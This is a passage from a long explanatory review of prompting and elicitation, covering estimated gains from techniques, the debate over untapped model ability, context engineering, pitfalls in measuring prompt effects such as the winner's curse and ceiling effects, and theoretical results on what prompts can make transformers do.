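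| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 on GSM8K | None | Up to 10 times |
| An agent that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
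| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on factual and mathematical questions | About 0.1% | No change |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | About 0.31% | No change |

Davidson and colleagues give three reasons to expect more gains of this kind. First, researchers have combined techniques successfully. One team, for example, used carefully cleaned training data and then took a majority vote over many solutions. Second, later versions of a technique tend to improve on earlier ones, and several methods have already outperformed the original chain-of-thought prompts. Third, many techniques work only when a model is large enough, so larger models may make new ones possible. Davidson and colleagues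 therefore recommend a "safety buffer" in tests for dangerous capabilities, similar to the safety margin METR suggests.

The historical record supports continued gains from elicitation much better than it supports continued gains from wording. Only two of the techniques in the review are prompting in the narrow sense, and the largest figures come from fine-tuning. The figures are rough. On the MATH mathematics test, one calculation of the gain from clean data and voting gives 1,200,000, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a sign that the calculation breaks down. A high figure can also mean that extra training hardly helps on a particular test, which makes any other improvement look enormous. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the teams who introduced the techniques may have chosen tests that made their techniques look good.

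An appendix to the review contains some evidence that the gains are fading. The reviewers repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with more recent models on different sets of questions and found smaller gains. Because the questions changed along with the models, this doesn't establish a trend. The review leaves open how the gains change with training compute and how much all the techniques combined could add.

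AI safety researchers often call the elicitation gap an overhang, and they disagree about its size. Those who think it is large point out that when OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. Thousands of researchers spent years working with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Companies now replace their main models within months, so nobody studies any one of them for as long. Elicitation could be very worthwhile, and researchers might still choose to train the next model instead because that yields even larger gains.

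Critics argue that if the overhang is large, someone should be able to name a task that current models fail but could do with a better general-purpose prompt or harness. In their experience, a model that cannot fix a hard bug in unfamiliar code usually seems to lack the ability, whatever the prompt. They add that detailed prompts for a single task often succeed because a person has already done part of the thinking. Greenblatt and colleagues did not count the French–English dictionary as part of a reasonable prompt for much the same reason.

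The critics also argue that reinforcement learning has already brought out most of the abilities that were easy to reach, at least on tasks like those used in training, so months of work on a harness may gain less than waiting six months for a better model. Some of them accept that models may still perform well below what they are capable of on messy tasks whose results are hard to check, because developers can't train on those as easily.

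People who believe the overhang is large reply that failing to think of an example today is weak evidence against it, because few people three years ago could have listed the methods now in use. Their best case is reasoning models, where reinforcement learning got much better results out of base models than prompts had. This suggests that those models had more unused ability than most people thought. But training brought out that ability, so the result is much better evidence that an elicitation gap existed than that an undiscovered prompt could have closed it.

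An informative experiment would be to try to bring a model from a year or two ago up to the level of current models by prompting alone. If this worked, it would show that better prompts could have produced a large gain in the older model all along. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that no such prompts exist, but repeated failures by skilled teams would make it less likely that they do.

### Gains move from wording to context

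People who expect the gains to shift to other parts of prompting accept that clever phrasing is losing its value. They argue that users will still need to say precisely what they want and to supply facts the model lacks. Better models won't remove either need, because the missing information is in the user's head or a company's files, or concerns events after training.

Suppose two shops send a model identical requests for a customer email stating their refund period, without saying what it is. One shop allows 14 days and the other 30. The model has the same probabilities p(y | x) for both shops, and its probabilities of writing "14 days" and "30 days" can't add up to more than 1. Its average chance of getting the period right is therefore at most 50%, however capable it is. Adding each shop's refund policy to the context removes this limit. A good model might ask for the policy or look it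 up, but the gain would still come from new information entering the context.

Drew Breunig, a writer on AI who co-founded a company working on automatic prompt optimisation, argued for this view in an October 2026 talk. When he proposed a handbook on context engineering in June 2025, the publisher asked how he knew it wouldn't be obsolete within weeks. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalls replying that giving clear, consistent instructions without irrelevant material would always be a challenge, however good AI became. He compared it with instructing colleagues. People still struggle to convey instructions and ideas to them, even though they are as intelligent as anyone could ask. Breunig has a commercial interest in this being true, but the comparison doesn't depend on that interest.

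*Prompt Engineering*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also expects text prompts to stay important, because text is a main way we tell other people what we want, although it considers prompt engineering a small part of the whole. Rowe, in *Management, not magic*, credits Ethan Mollick of Wharton with the observation that prompting is essentially management, because it involves explaining what is needed, providing background and giving feedback on drafts. "Beyond Generative Artificial Intelligence" reports a related argument that formulating a problem well is a more lasting skill than writing prompts, partly because a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

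Supplying facts has become harder as models have started to work as agents. Willison (2025) quotes the designer Matt Webb, who coined the term "context plumbing" for this work. Emails arrive, people edit documents and tools change, usually away from where the model runs, so someone has to build connections that carry this information to the model. The abstract of a talk at QCon London, a software conference, describes the central question as what a model needs to see and what it should never see. According to *The State of Context Engineering in Early 2026* (2026), Anthropic popularized the term "context engineering" in September 2025, but the practices were already more than a year old.

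A larger context window might seem to make this selection unnecessary. Breunig describes how, at the end of 2024, many people hoped to put everything into the context and let the model sort it out. Windows had grown from about 128,000 tokens to a million, and Meta later released a model, Llama 4 Scout, with a window of ten million that never really caught on. He lists four ways in which a long context can go wrong:

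- An error gets into the context and the model keeps relying on it, which he calls poisoning.
- The context becomes so long that the model concentrates on it and neglects what it learned in training (distraction).
- Irrelevant material affects the answer (confusion).
- Instructions, tool descriptions and other information contradict each other (clash).

Breunig's example of poisoning comes from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model playing a Pokémon game. In the 1996 game, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him lemonade, but in the 2004 remake the drink is tea. The model repeatedly acted as though it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. Breunig also turns off the memory feature in chatbots, because it mixes notes about his work with notes about a project with his son.

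These failures show that selecting context matters for current models, but not that it always will. A better model might ignore irrelevant notes or discard a mistaken belief about tea. The claim that difficulty will last "no matter how good" AI gets rests on the comparison with colleagues and on the need to supply missing information.

A later forecast by Altman casts doubt on even this part of the argument. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes him saying that OpenAI is not far from a model that "just knows all of your context", with access to the user's computer and browser. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that the important skill will be delegating rather than prompting. If they are right, users will spend much less time supplying background. The model would still need that information, but the harness would supply it instead of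 the user. Access to a user's files also wouldn't show what they want if they haven't decided, or if two documents contradict each other.

### Where the views conflict

Gains from wording could fade while gains from context last. In 2022, Altman expected magic words to disappear but clear ideas to keep their value. Penn Today, reporting the Wharton researchers' advice, says organisations are likely to benefit more from how they frame tasks, what material they provide and how they check results than from adding personas. *Context Engineering* (2026), a paper on systems of cooperating agents, calls it a mistake to declare prompt engineering dead, because prompt quality still determines output quality when one person asks a model one question. But it treats prompting as a basic skill and concentrates on designing the whole context.

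A large overhang is also compatible with a shrinking prompting gain, because the ceiling is unknown. The overhang grows from one model generation to the next if the ceiling rises faster than the best score anyone obtains, and that can happen even as the baseline prompt comes to score as well as every known technique. If most of the untapped ability requires tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning, believers in an overhang and practitioners of context engineering could at least agree that tools are one place to look for it.

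Two disagreements remain. One is how often some undiscovered wording would do much better than a clear, complete request on the newest models. People who expect gains to fade or move would say rarely, and people who believe in large untapped gains would say often. The other is whether gains from context will last once software gathers the context automatically. The gain could stay large indefinitely compared with a model that has no access to the user's information, but the gain from a user's extra effort could become small compared with an ordinary product that collects the information by default.

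Few of the people quoted here have made predictions detailed enough to test, so most of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | If gains fade | If large gains remain untapped | If gains move to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far can prompts reach in principle? | Perhaps far, but a plain request already gets most of the way on newer models | Much further than any known prompt has shown | As far as the information in the context allows; rewording cannot supply a missing fact |
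| How does prompting compare with training? | Training absorbs useful prompts, so the next model needs them less | Training reveals abilities that known prompts missed, and better prompts could reach some of them | Training improves general skill, but private and recent facts still have to come through the context |
| What happens across model generations? | The same techniques add less, even on tasks that remain difficult | Old tricks expire, but new ones add as much or more | Gains from phrasing shrink, while gains from missing information persist |
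| What does automatic search for prompts return? | Little over a clear baseline prompt, and less with each generation | Large gains that continue as the search grows | Little from paraphrasing, more when the search adds information about the task |
| What do better context and a better harness return? | Gains that shrink as models and products gather what they need by default | Large gains, especially from new combinations of techniques | The largest and most lasting gains |

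## How prompting gains are measured, and how the measurement can mislead

Testing these predictions requires comparing prompting gains across models. These gains are often only a few points, and changing the question layout or the scoring rule alone can shift scores by as much.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of two prompts should use the same version of the model, since a name such as GPT-4o covers several. It should also use the same questions, and it should give both prompts the same token budget, because a prompt that leads the model to write more also gives it more test-time compute.

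A comparison of two prompts is fair only if the program that extracts the answers works equally well on the outputs of both. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave five small models questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The models averaged 79.6% over four ordinary prompts but 14.2% with a prompt that asked for a chain of thought, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The program took the first character of the output as the answer, and with the chain-of-thought prompt the output often began with a word such as "Let" or "Looking". When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same outputs for phrases such as "Final answer", the score rose to 75.5%. From the original scores, a reader would have wrongly concluded that asking for reasoning greatly reduces accuracy.

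Models usually pick tokens at random, so a prompt's score also changes from one run to the next. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025), a study of undergraduate thermodynamics questions, compared 17 prompts over 51 runs. The prompts' mean accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, and the random scatter in a mean of three runs was about 3 points. If the prompts were equally good, scatter of that size would typically leave about 11 points between the best and the worst, so the 18-point range probably reflects some real differences.

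Repeating the runs doesn't make up for having too few questions. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test with three prompts: a minimal question, an expert persona with a detailed method, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. On a 77-question test, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% respectively, a statistically significant difference. On 1,037 other questions it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, so the apparent gain of 17 points on the smaller test was almost certainly due to chance.

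Researchers can compare two prompts on the same questions by counting only those that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI systems that check clinical notes, a new prompt scored 5.2 points higher on a small set of consultations. Of the cases where the two prompts differed, the new one was right on eight and the old one on three. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur 23% of the time by chance. The gain disappeared on other data.

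Finally, the baseline should be a prompt that a competent user might write, which states the task and the expected form of the answer.

### Prompt sensitivity in older models

The best-known measurements of prompt sensitivity date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of few-shot prompts, such as separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tried ten layouts for each task and calculated the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

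The median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points, and the largest, with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, was 76. On one task, identifying the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after the labels "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. If a researcher had happened to use the colons in the baseline prompt but not when testing a new technique, the technique would have appeared to add 78 points.

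Scores still depended on the prompt's layout when models were larger, saw more examples or had been instruction-tuned. In a wider search of 320 layouts, the median spread was 17.1 points for the largest LLaMA-2 and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, although Sclar and colleagues marked the two models' answers by different rules. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of the two larger LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least 2 points, changing the layout put the other ahead by at least 2 points 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible layouts. That range widens as more layouts are tested, so spreads from different studies are hard to compare.

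### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Models from 2024 could still be very sensitive to layout. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried thirty characters as the separator between examples in a prompt, and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the gap between the best and worst separators was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B, and a Llama model nearly nine times larger was no less sensitive. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". But its average was 69.3%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The choice between most of the other separators therefore mattered much less than the 46-point gap suggests. Telling the model which separator the prompt used helped, and raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by 14.2 points.

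Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and six tests. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules, such as comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, and again with another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 28 points with the automatic rule and 0.5 points with the judge. On MATH, where the automatic rules recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave similarly steady scores. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge.

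This is good evidence that crude marking exaggerates sensitivity, but some sensitivity remains. In the human check, all 12 templates led to the same verdict on 73% of questions, but on only 52% in GPQA Diamond, which contains very difficult science questions. The average hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Most of the templates were also rewordings by GPT-4o, and such rewordings may be unusually harmless.

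*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of prompt change on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On six multiple-choice tests, it measured how far scores with the worst variant of each kind fell below those with the original prompt. When a language model reworded the prompts, scores fell by 0.4 points for Claude, 5.7 for GPT-5 and at most 1.2 for the six open-weight models. Typos, altered spacing and similar changes to words lowered every model's score by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Averaged over all kinds of change, the loss was 2.6 points for Claude, 5.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 to 11.5 for the open-weight models. Asking Claude to reason first reduced its average loss from typos and similar errors only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

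These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so they couldn't separate the effect of a change from random variation, and the worst variant's score partly reflects bad luck. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may explain its poor results.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found that larger and instruction-tuned ones were less sensitive. However, they measured changes in how particular combinations of words influenced the model internally, which can occur without changing the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured accuracy in ten models of one to eight billion parameters and found no reliable relationship between sensitivity and size.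 *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that, among models that also process images, variation fell with size in one family, rose in another, and was still substantial in the GPT-5.2 family.

None of these studies runs the same prompts, tests and marking rules on several generations of models, so they can't establish a trend. They do suggest that fair rewording matters much less than it seemed to in 2023, at least for most models, and that typos and odd formatting still matter. Researchers should therefore check a small gain by testing several versions of each prompt being compared.

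### How the pass mark changes the result

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 100 times with each of four prompts. The baseline prompt told the model to give its answer in the form "The correct answer is". The second left out that instruction, and the other two kept it but began with "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". The models often gave different answers to the same question, even though the settings were meant to minimise randomness.

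The researchers gave the model 100 attempts at each question and used three pass marks for getting it right: 100 correct attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. The table shows how far the baseline prompt scored above 25% (the score they used for guessing) and the gain from including the format instruction.

| Correct attempts needed | GPT-4o, margin over 25% | GPT-4o mini, margin over 25% | GPT-4o, gain from format instruction | GPT-4o mini, gain from format instruction |
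|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 points (not significant) | 4.5 points (not significant) | 8.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 90 | 11.1 points | 7.6 points (not significant) | 5.6 points (borderline) | 10.1 points |
| 51 | 21.7 points | 14.1 points | 1.5 points (not significant) | −1.5 points (not significant) |

Both models did significantly better than 25% at the most lenient pass mark, but neither did at the strictest, which required answering a question correctly 100 times in a row. Using 25% as the baseline for the strictest mark is harsh, because a model that guessed afresh each time would have almost no chance of meeting it.

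The pass mark has just as much effect on the measured gain from prompting. The format instruction raises GPT-4o mini's score by 12 points if every attempt must succeed, but not at all if a majority is enough. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without increasing the number of questions they usually got right. A hospital that can't tolerate errors would need a different figure from a user who takes the most common of several answers. A researcher who chose the pass mark after seeing the results could report either a large gain or none.

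Politeness made little difference overall, but on individual questions the choice between "Please" and "I order" changed GPT-4o's success rate by up to 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Nobody could have predicted from the questions which wording would help, so these effects have little practical use.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

Suppose that a researcher writes twenty prompts and tries each on 100 questions. All twenty have a true accuracy of 60%, meaning that each would score 60% on an unlimited supply of similar questions. A score on 100 questions varies by chance around that figure, with a standard error of

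√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about

60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

That looks like a gain of 9 points over a typical baseline, but the winning prompt is no better than the other nineteen. Trying a hundred prompts would raise the false gain to about 12 points. Using 400 questions would halve the false gain, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

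The calculation assumes that the prompts' errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt were tested on its own random set of questions. Usually, all twenty prompts are tested on the same questions, so an easy set raises every score together and doesn't help one prompt beat another. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same question, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it falls from about 9 points to 4.6, which is still larger than many of the gains that researchers report.

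Statisticians call this the winner's curse. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, it arises because researchers choose the prompt and measure its performance on the same data. To avoid it, researchers hold out a test set that plays no part in writing or choosing the prompt, then test the baseline and the chosen prompt on it once, at the end.

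Held-out tests show that the problem is common with prompt optimisers, which may try dozens of candidates:

- In one experiment in *SPLICE* (2026), the best prompt beat the starting prompt by 5.9 points on the questions used to choose it, and by 0.1 points on the test set.
- *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a search that accepted one of twenty edits to a set of instructions. The edit raised the score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the selection questions but lowered it by 3.2 points on held-out ones. Another search, on mathematics problems, gained 6.0 points on the selection questions and kept 4.4 of them.
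- Seventeen optimised prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) gained 7.9 points on average during tuning and 5.2 on new questions, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

Besides chance, the loss could come from an optimiser tailoring the prompt to the questions it sees. But *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) finds that the loss for the best of several rewrites is close to what a model of pure noise predicts.

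The same bias can affect published scores even when no one runs a formal prompt search. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares their reported scores with the scores from a range of plausible prompts. For most models, the reported score was above the median across those prompts. Developers may have reported results from the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to mislead.

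### Ceiling effects

Gains can shrink simply because a test leaves little room for them, as with MedQA. If the baseline prompt scores 96%, no technique can add more than 4 points.

GPT-5 scored 98.8% on the 1,037 LSAT questions with the minimal prompt, so a better prompt could have added at most 1.2 points. Ku found that GPT-5's scores with the three prompts were equivalent to within 2 points. This shows that none of the prompts did much harm, but a gain of more than 2 points was impossible anyway. The weaker models' results are more informative because those models had more room to improve. QwQ-32B scored 93.2%, 93.3% and 93.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%. The smaller model could have gained 43 points, but neither the persona nor the detailed method had much effect.

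Models can also look less sensitive to prompts when they score near a benchmark's maximum. Some models that Hua and colleagues tested scored about 96% on ARC-Challenge, so a better template could have raised their scores by only about four points.

One remedy is to report the share of remaining errors that the technique removes. With scores in per cent, S₀ for the baseline prompt and S₁ for the new one, this is

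Share of errors removed = (S₁ − S₀) / (100 − S₀)

In the earlier example, a technique added 8 points to a score of 80% and 2 points to a score of 95%, removing 40% of the errors both times. If it had added only half a point to the 95% score, it would have removed 10% of the errors, which would be some reason to think it had become less useful.

This share becomes unreliable close to the ceiling. A score of 96% on 1,000 questions leaves 40 errors, so a chance change in four answers moves the share by 10 percentage points. Some of those 40 may be mistakes in the answer key, which no prompt can correct, and the rest may be on harder questions than the ones an older model missed. Researchers therefore also need harder tasks. If a technique adds 20 points to an older model's score of 60%, but only 3 points to a newer model's score of 60% on a harder test of the same kind, a ceiling can't explain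 the difference.

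## What a prompt can and cannot make a model do in principle

Nobody can try all 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of twenty tokens, so test scores alone can't establish how well the best one would do. Some researchers have instead tried to prove which outputs prompts can and can't produce. Most of the proofs concern simplified or purpose-built models, and many rely on soft prompts. A model normally converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt supplies the vectors directly, so software can adjust the numbers freely and they needn't correspond to any word. Chatbot users can write only ordinary text, called a hard prompt, so results about soft prompts may not apply to them.

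### Which outputs a prompt can force

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow a concept from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft. Suppose that a text x₀ is fixed and someone may put a prompt u of at most k tokens in front of it. The reachable set contains every output that some such prompt could make the model produce:

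Rₖ(x₀) = {y : for some u of at most k tokens, the model continues u + x₀ with y}

The model always picks the most probable next token in this analysis, so each prompt leads to exactly one output.

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on the reachable set of a single self-attention layer. Self-attention is the part of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, where information passes between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens in the context. Suppose someone wants the layer's output for token i of x₀ to be a particular vector. Without a prompt, the output usually has a part that points in the wrong direction, perpendicular to the desired vector, and the prompt has to cancel it. If dᵢ is the length of that part, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output when, for any token i,

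dᵢ > k × γᵢ, where γᵢ = e^α × σ × M / gᵢ

M is the greatest length of a prompt token's vector, and σ is the most the layer can stretch a vector before averaging it. The factor e^α caps a prompt token's weight before the layer scales the weights to add up to 1, and gᵢ is the total weight on the tokens of x₀. Each prompt token can therefore correct the output by at most γᵢ, and k tokens by at most kγᵢ, so longer prompts can reach more outputs.

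The theorem can rule outputs out, but it can't show that the remaining ones are reachable. It also covers one layer, while language models stack many, so Bhargava and colleagues investigated whole models by experiment. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles, chose a next token, and had software search for a prompt of up to ten tokens that would make it the most probable one. These are the results for Falcon-7B, a model from 2023 that is now obsolete:

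| Chosen next token | Share of cases in which the search succeeded |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the article | 97.2% |
| One of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | 89.4% |
| A token picked at random from the model's whole ranking | 46.4% |

Two other models of the time, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B, gave similar results on the first two tests. A prompt of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least probable tokens the most probable. The true rates may be higher, because the search can miss a prompt that works.

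Forcing one token is much easier than improving a model's answers. The software started with the target token, had access to the model's internal calculations, and produced a separate prompt for every passage. To force a correct answer this way, someone would have to know the answer before the search began. A useful prompt has to work on many questions that its writer can't answer in advance.

Short prompts also can't produce most long outputs, because there are far fewer short prompts than long outputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens and 10¹⁰⁰ possible outputs of twenty. If each prompt leads to one output, these prompts can reach at most one output in 10⁵⁰. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit that also covers models that pick tokens at random. Most of the unreachable outputs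 are gibberish, so the limit hardly matters for ordinary prose, but a short prompt can't make a model write out an arbitrary long string, such as a random encryption key.

### Prompts as programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that a single fixed model could carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right prompt. More precisely, there is a transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt π for which

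readout(Γ(π + x)) = φ(x) for every input x

Here Γ(π + x) is the text the model generates, and readout is a simple program that extracts the answer from it. The same finite prompt has to work for every input, and there may be infinitely many, so the prompt can't just list the answers.

The proof constructs Γ starting from an imaginary machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. The machine's instructions let it move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on whether the current digit is 0 or 1, and halt. Such a machine can compute anything computable. The prompt is a program for this machine, written in an alphabet of 23 tokens. Γ runs the program by recording each step in its chain of thought, which it uses to determine the tapes' contents and the next instruction. A computation that takes t steps on a standard theoretical machine needs a chain of thought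 whose length grows no faster than t × log t.

The chain of thought is essential. According to work that Qiu and colleagues cite, transformers that answer without one can't even determine whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones. This supports the earlier explanation of chain-of-thought prompting, that the model uses the written steps to reach its answer.

Γ is a program interpreter that Qiu and colleagues designed for their proof, not a model that learned from text. They also assume that attention goes entirely to the highest-scoring tokens and that arithmetic is exact, though they show separately that a modest number of digits is enough. The theorem establishes that the transformer design allows a prompt to act as a program, but not that any trained model would run one reliably. If a real model carried out each step correctly 99.9% of the time and never repaired a mistake,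 it would finish a 1,000-step program correctly 37% of the time and a 10,000-step program about once in 22,000 attempts.

Somebody also has to write the program. A prompt that makes Γ factorise numbers contains a method for factorising them, so the theorem doesn't help someone who has no such method.

### Prompts as tables of values

Other existence proofs treat the model as a function from numbers to numbers. A network is a universal approximator if, with suitable settings, it can come as close as desired to any continuous function, one whose output has no sudden jumps. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, can do this with its weights fixed. The settings are the vectors of a prefix, a kind of soft prompt that goes directly into the attention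 layers. The paper also gives bounds on the prefix length needed for a desired precision.

Yu and colleagues list this among the results for specially designed transformers, despite the word "pretrained" in that title. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses an even more artificial model in its proof, replacing a standard component of a transformer's first layer with eight layers so that short prompts are enough. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a review, notes that nobody had yet explored how well prompting can approximate discrete functions. This gap is important for language because text consists of discrete tokens.

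Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that special design isn't necessary. They consider one attention layer with random weights and no training at all, and construct a soft prompt that makes it approximate any function from a broad class of smooth ones. The prompt makes the layer imitate a standard statistical estimate. If f is the function, z₁, z₂ and so on are points at which its value is known, and q is a new input, the estimate is

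f̂(q) = Σⱼ K(q, zⱼ) × f(zⱼ) / Σⱼ K(q, zⱼ)

where K is large when zⱼ is close to q and small when it is far away. In other words, the estimate is an average of the known values in which nearby points count most. Attention already computes weighted averages, so the prompt can work as a table of values for the layer to look up and blend.

Such a table can become very long. If a function has one input between 0 and 1, and its output never changes faster than the input, a table with 50 evenly spaced entries keeps the error within 0.01. With ten inputs, the same spacing requires 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, entries. Hsu and Lai find a trade-off between the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the width of the network.

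A random network contains no information about the function f, so everything specific to f must come from the prompt. Universal approximation is therefore poor evidence that trained models have hidden abilities that the right prompt would bring out. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tuned prefixes for a randomly initialised GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on language tasks, and the model barely did better than always giving the most common answer. This result is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable prompt exists but not that training will find one of practical length.

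### How hard it is to find the prompt

Even if a good prompt exists, there may be no quick way to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether some hard prompt of reasonable length brings a model's error below a given level is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. This holds even when the task is a single question with a single answer. They translate a well-known logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that finding the prompt would solve the puzzle.

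The theorem is about the worst case, such as a transformer built to encode a logic puzzle. Models trained on text are different, and Bhargava and colleagues' search often found a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer. Even when software can't find the best prompt, it can still find one that beats the baseline. But unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, no fast search can always find the best prompt. Researchers therefore can't expect to learn how well a model could perform with the best prompt by running a better optimiser to the end.

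A prompt found on a sample of questions may also fail on others, as the winner's curse shows. Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for all prompts of up to L tokens at once, and so for any search among them. With N sample questions and a vocabulary of T tokens, the difference between a prompt's success rate on the sample and on all such questions is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(√(8 × L × ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 × ln(1/δ))) / √N

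With a vocabulary of 100,000 and prompts of twenty tokens, keeping the difference within 5 points with 95% probability takes about 780,000 questions. That many questions protects against the worst choice among 10¹⁰⁰ prompts, and a search that tries only a few dozen needs far fewer. The formula shows why longer prompts need more test questions. Yu and colleagues also construct cases where a prompt longer than the sample fits the sample perfectly but fails nearly everywhere else.

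### What a prefix does to attention

The structure of attention also limits what a prompt can change. Suppose a token in the question gives weights a₁, a₂ and so on, which add up to 1, to the tokens of the content, and that the resulting average is the vector o. Now add one prefix token with vector v, and let p be the share of attention that it attracts. Each of the old weights shrinks by the same factor, so

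new weight on token j = (1 − p) × aⱼ

new output = (1 − p) × o + p × v

If the attention weights on two content tokens were 0.8 and 0.2 and the prefix takes half of the attention, they become 0.4 and 0.1. The first token still gets four times as much as the second. The prefix has weakened the old output and pushed it towards v, but it hasn't changed how the content tokens are weighted relative to each other.

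*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) concludes that soft prompts (tuned input vectors) and prefixes (tuned vectors in every layer) are strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning, which can change how much attention the model gives each input token relative to the others. Soft prompts and prefixes can't teach a model a task that requires new attention patterns. Text prompts are even more restricted. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced prefixes, ranks text prompts as less expressive than soft prompts, and soft prompts as less expressive than prefixes.

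The calculation is exact for one layer whose input stays the same. In a deep model, the first layer's changed output becomes the second layer's input, so even an ordinary prompt can change the relative attention weights in later layers. The limit is also compatible with the later proof of universal approximation, because with many prefix tokens, the share of attention each one receives can vary with the token being processed. The added vector can therefore vary too, even though the weights within the content keep their proportions.

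The share p also depends on length, and Yu and colleagues derive limits at both extremes. When a hard prompt is much shorter than the answer, it barely changes the model's average error per token. But a short prompt can still control a long text. A request to write in French may determine the language of a whole essay while affecting the probabilities of only the first few words, because after that the French already written makes more French likely. The average error over a thousand tokens would hardly change.

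When the prompt is much longer than the answer, the question gets almost none of the attention, and the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of equal length that end in the same token. The theorem doesn't give the prompt length at which this happens in any existing model. Yu and colleagues also prove that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers using prompts of reasonable length. They explain that this doesn't contradict Turing completeness because the settings differ. One difference is that their transformer spreads attention over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes it, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' model all of the attention goes to the best matches.

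### Prompts as evidence about the task

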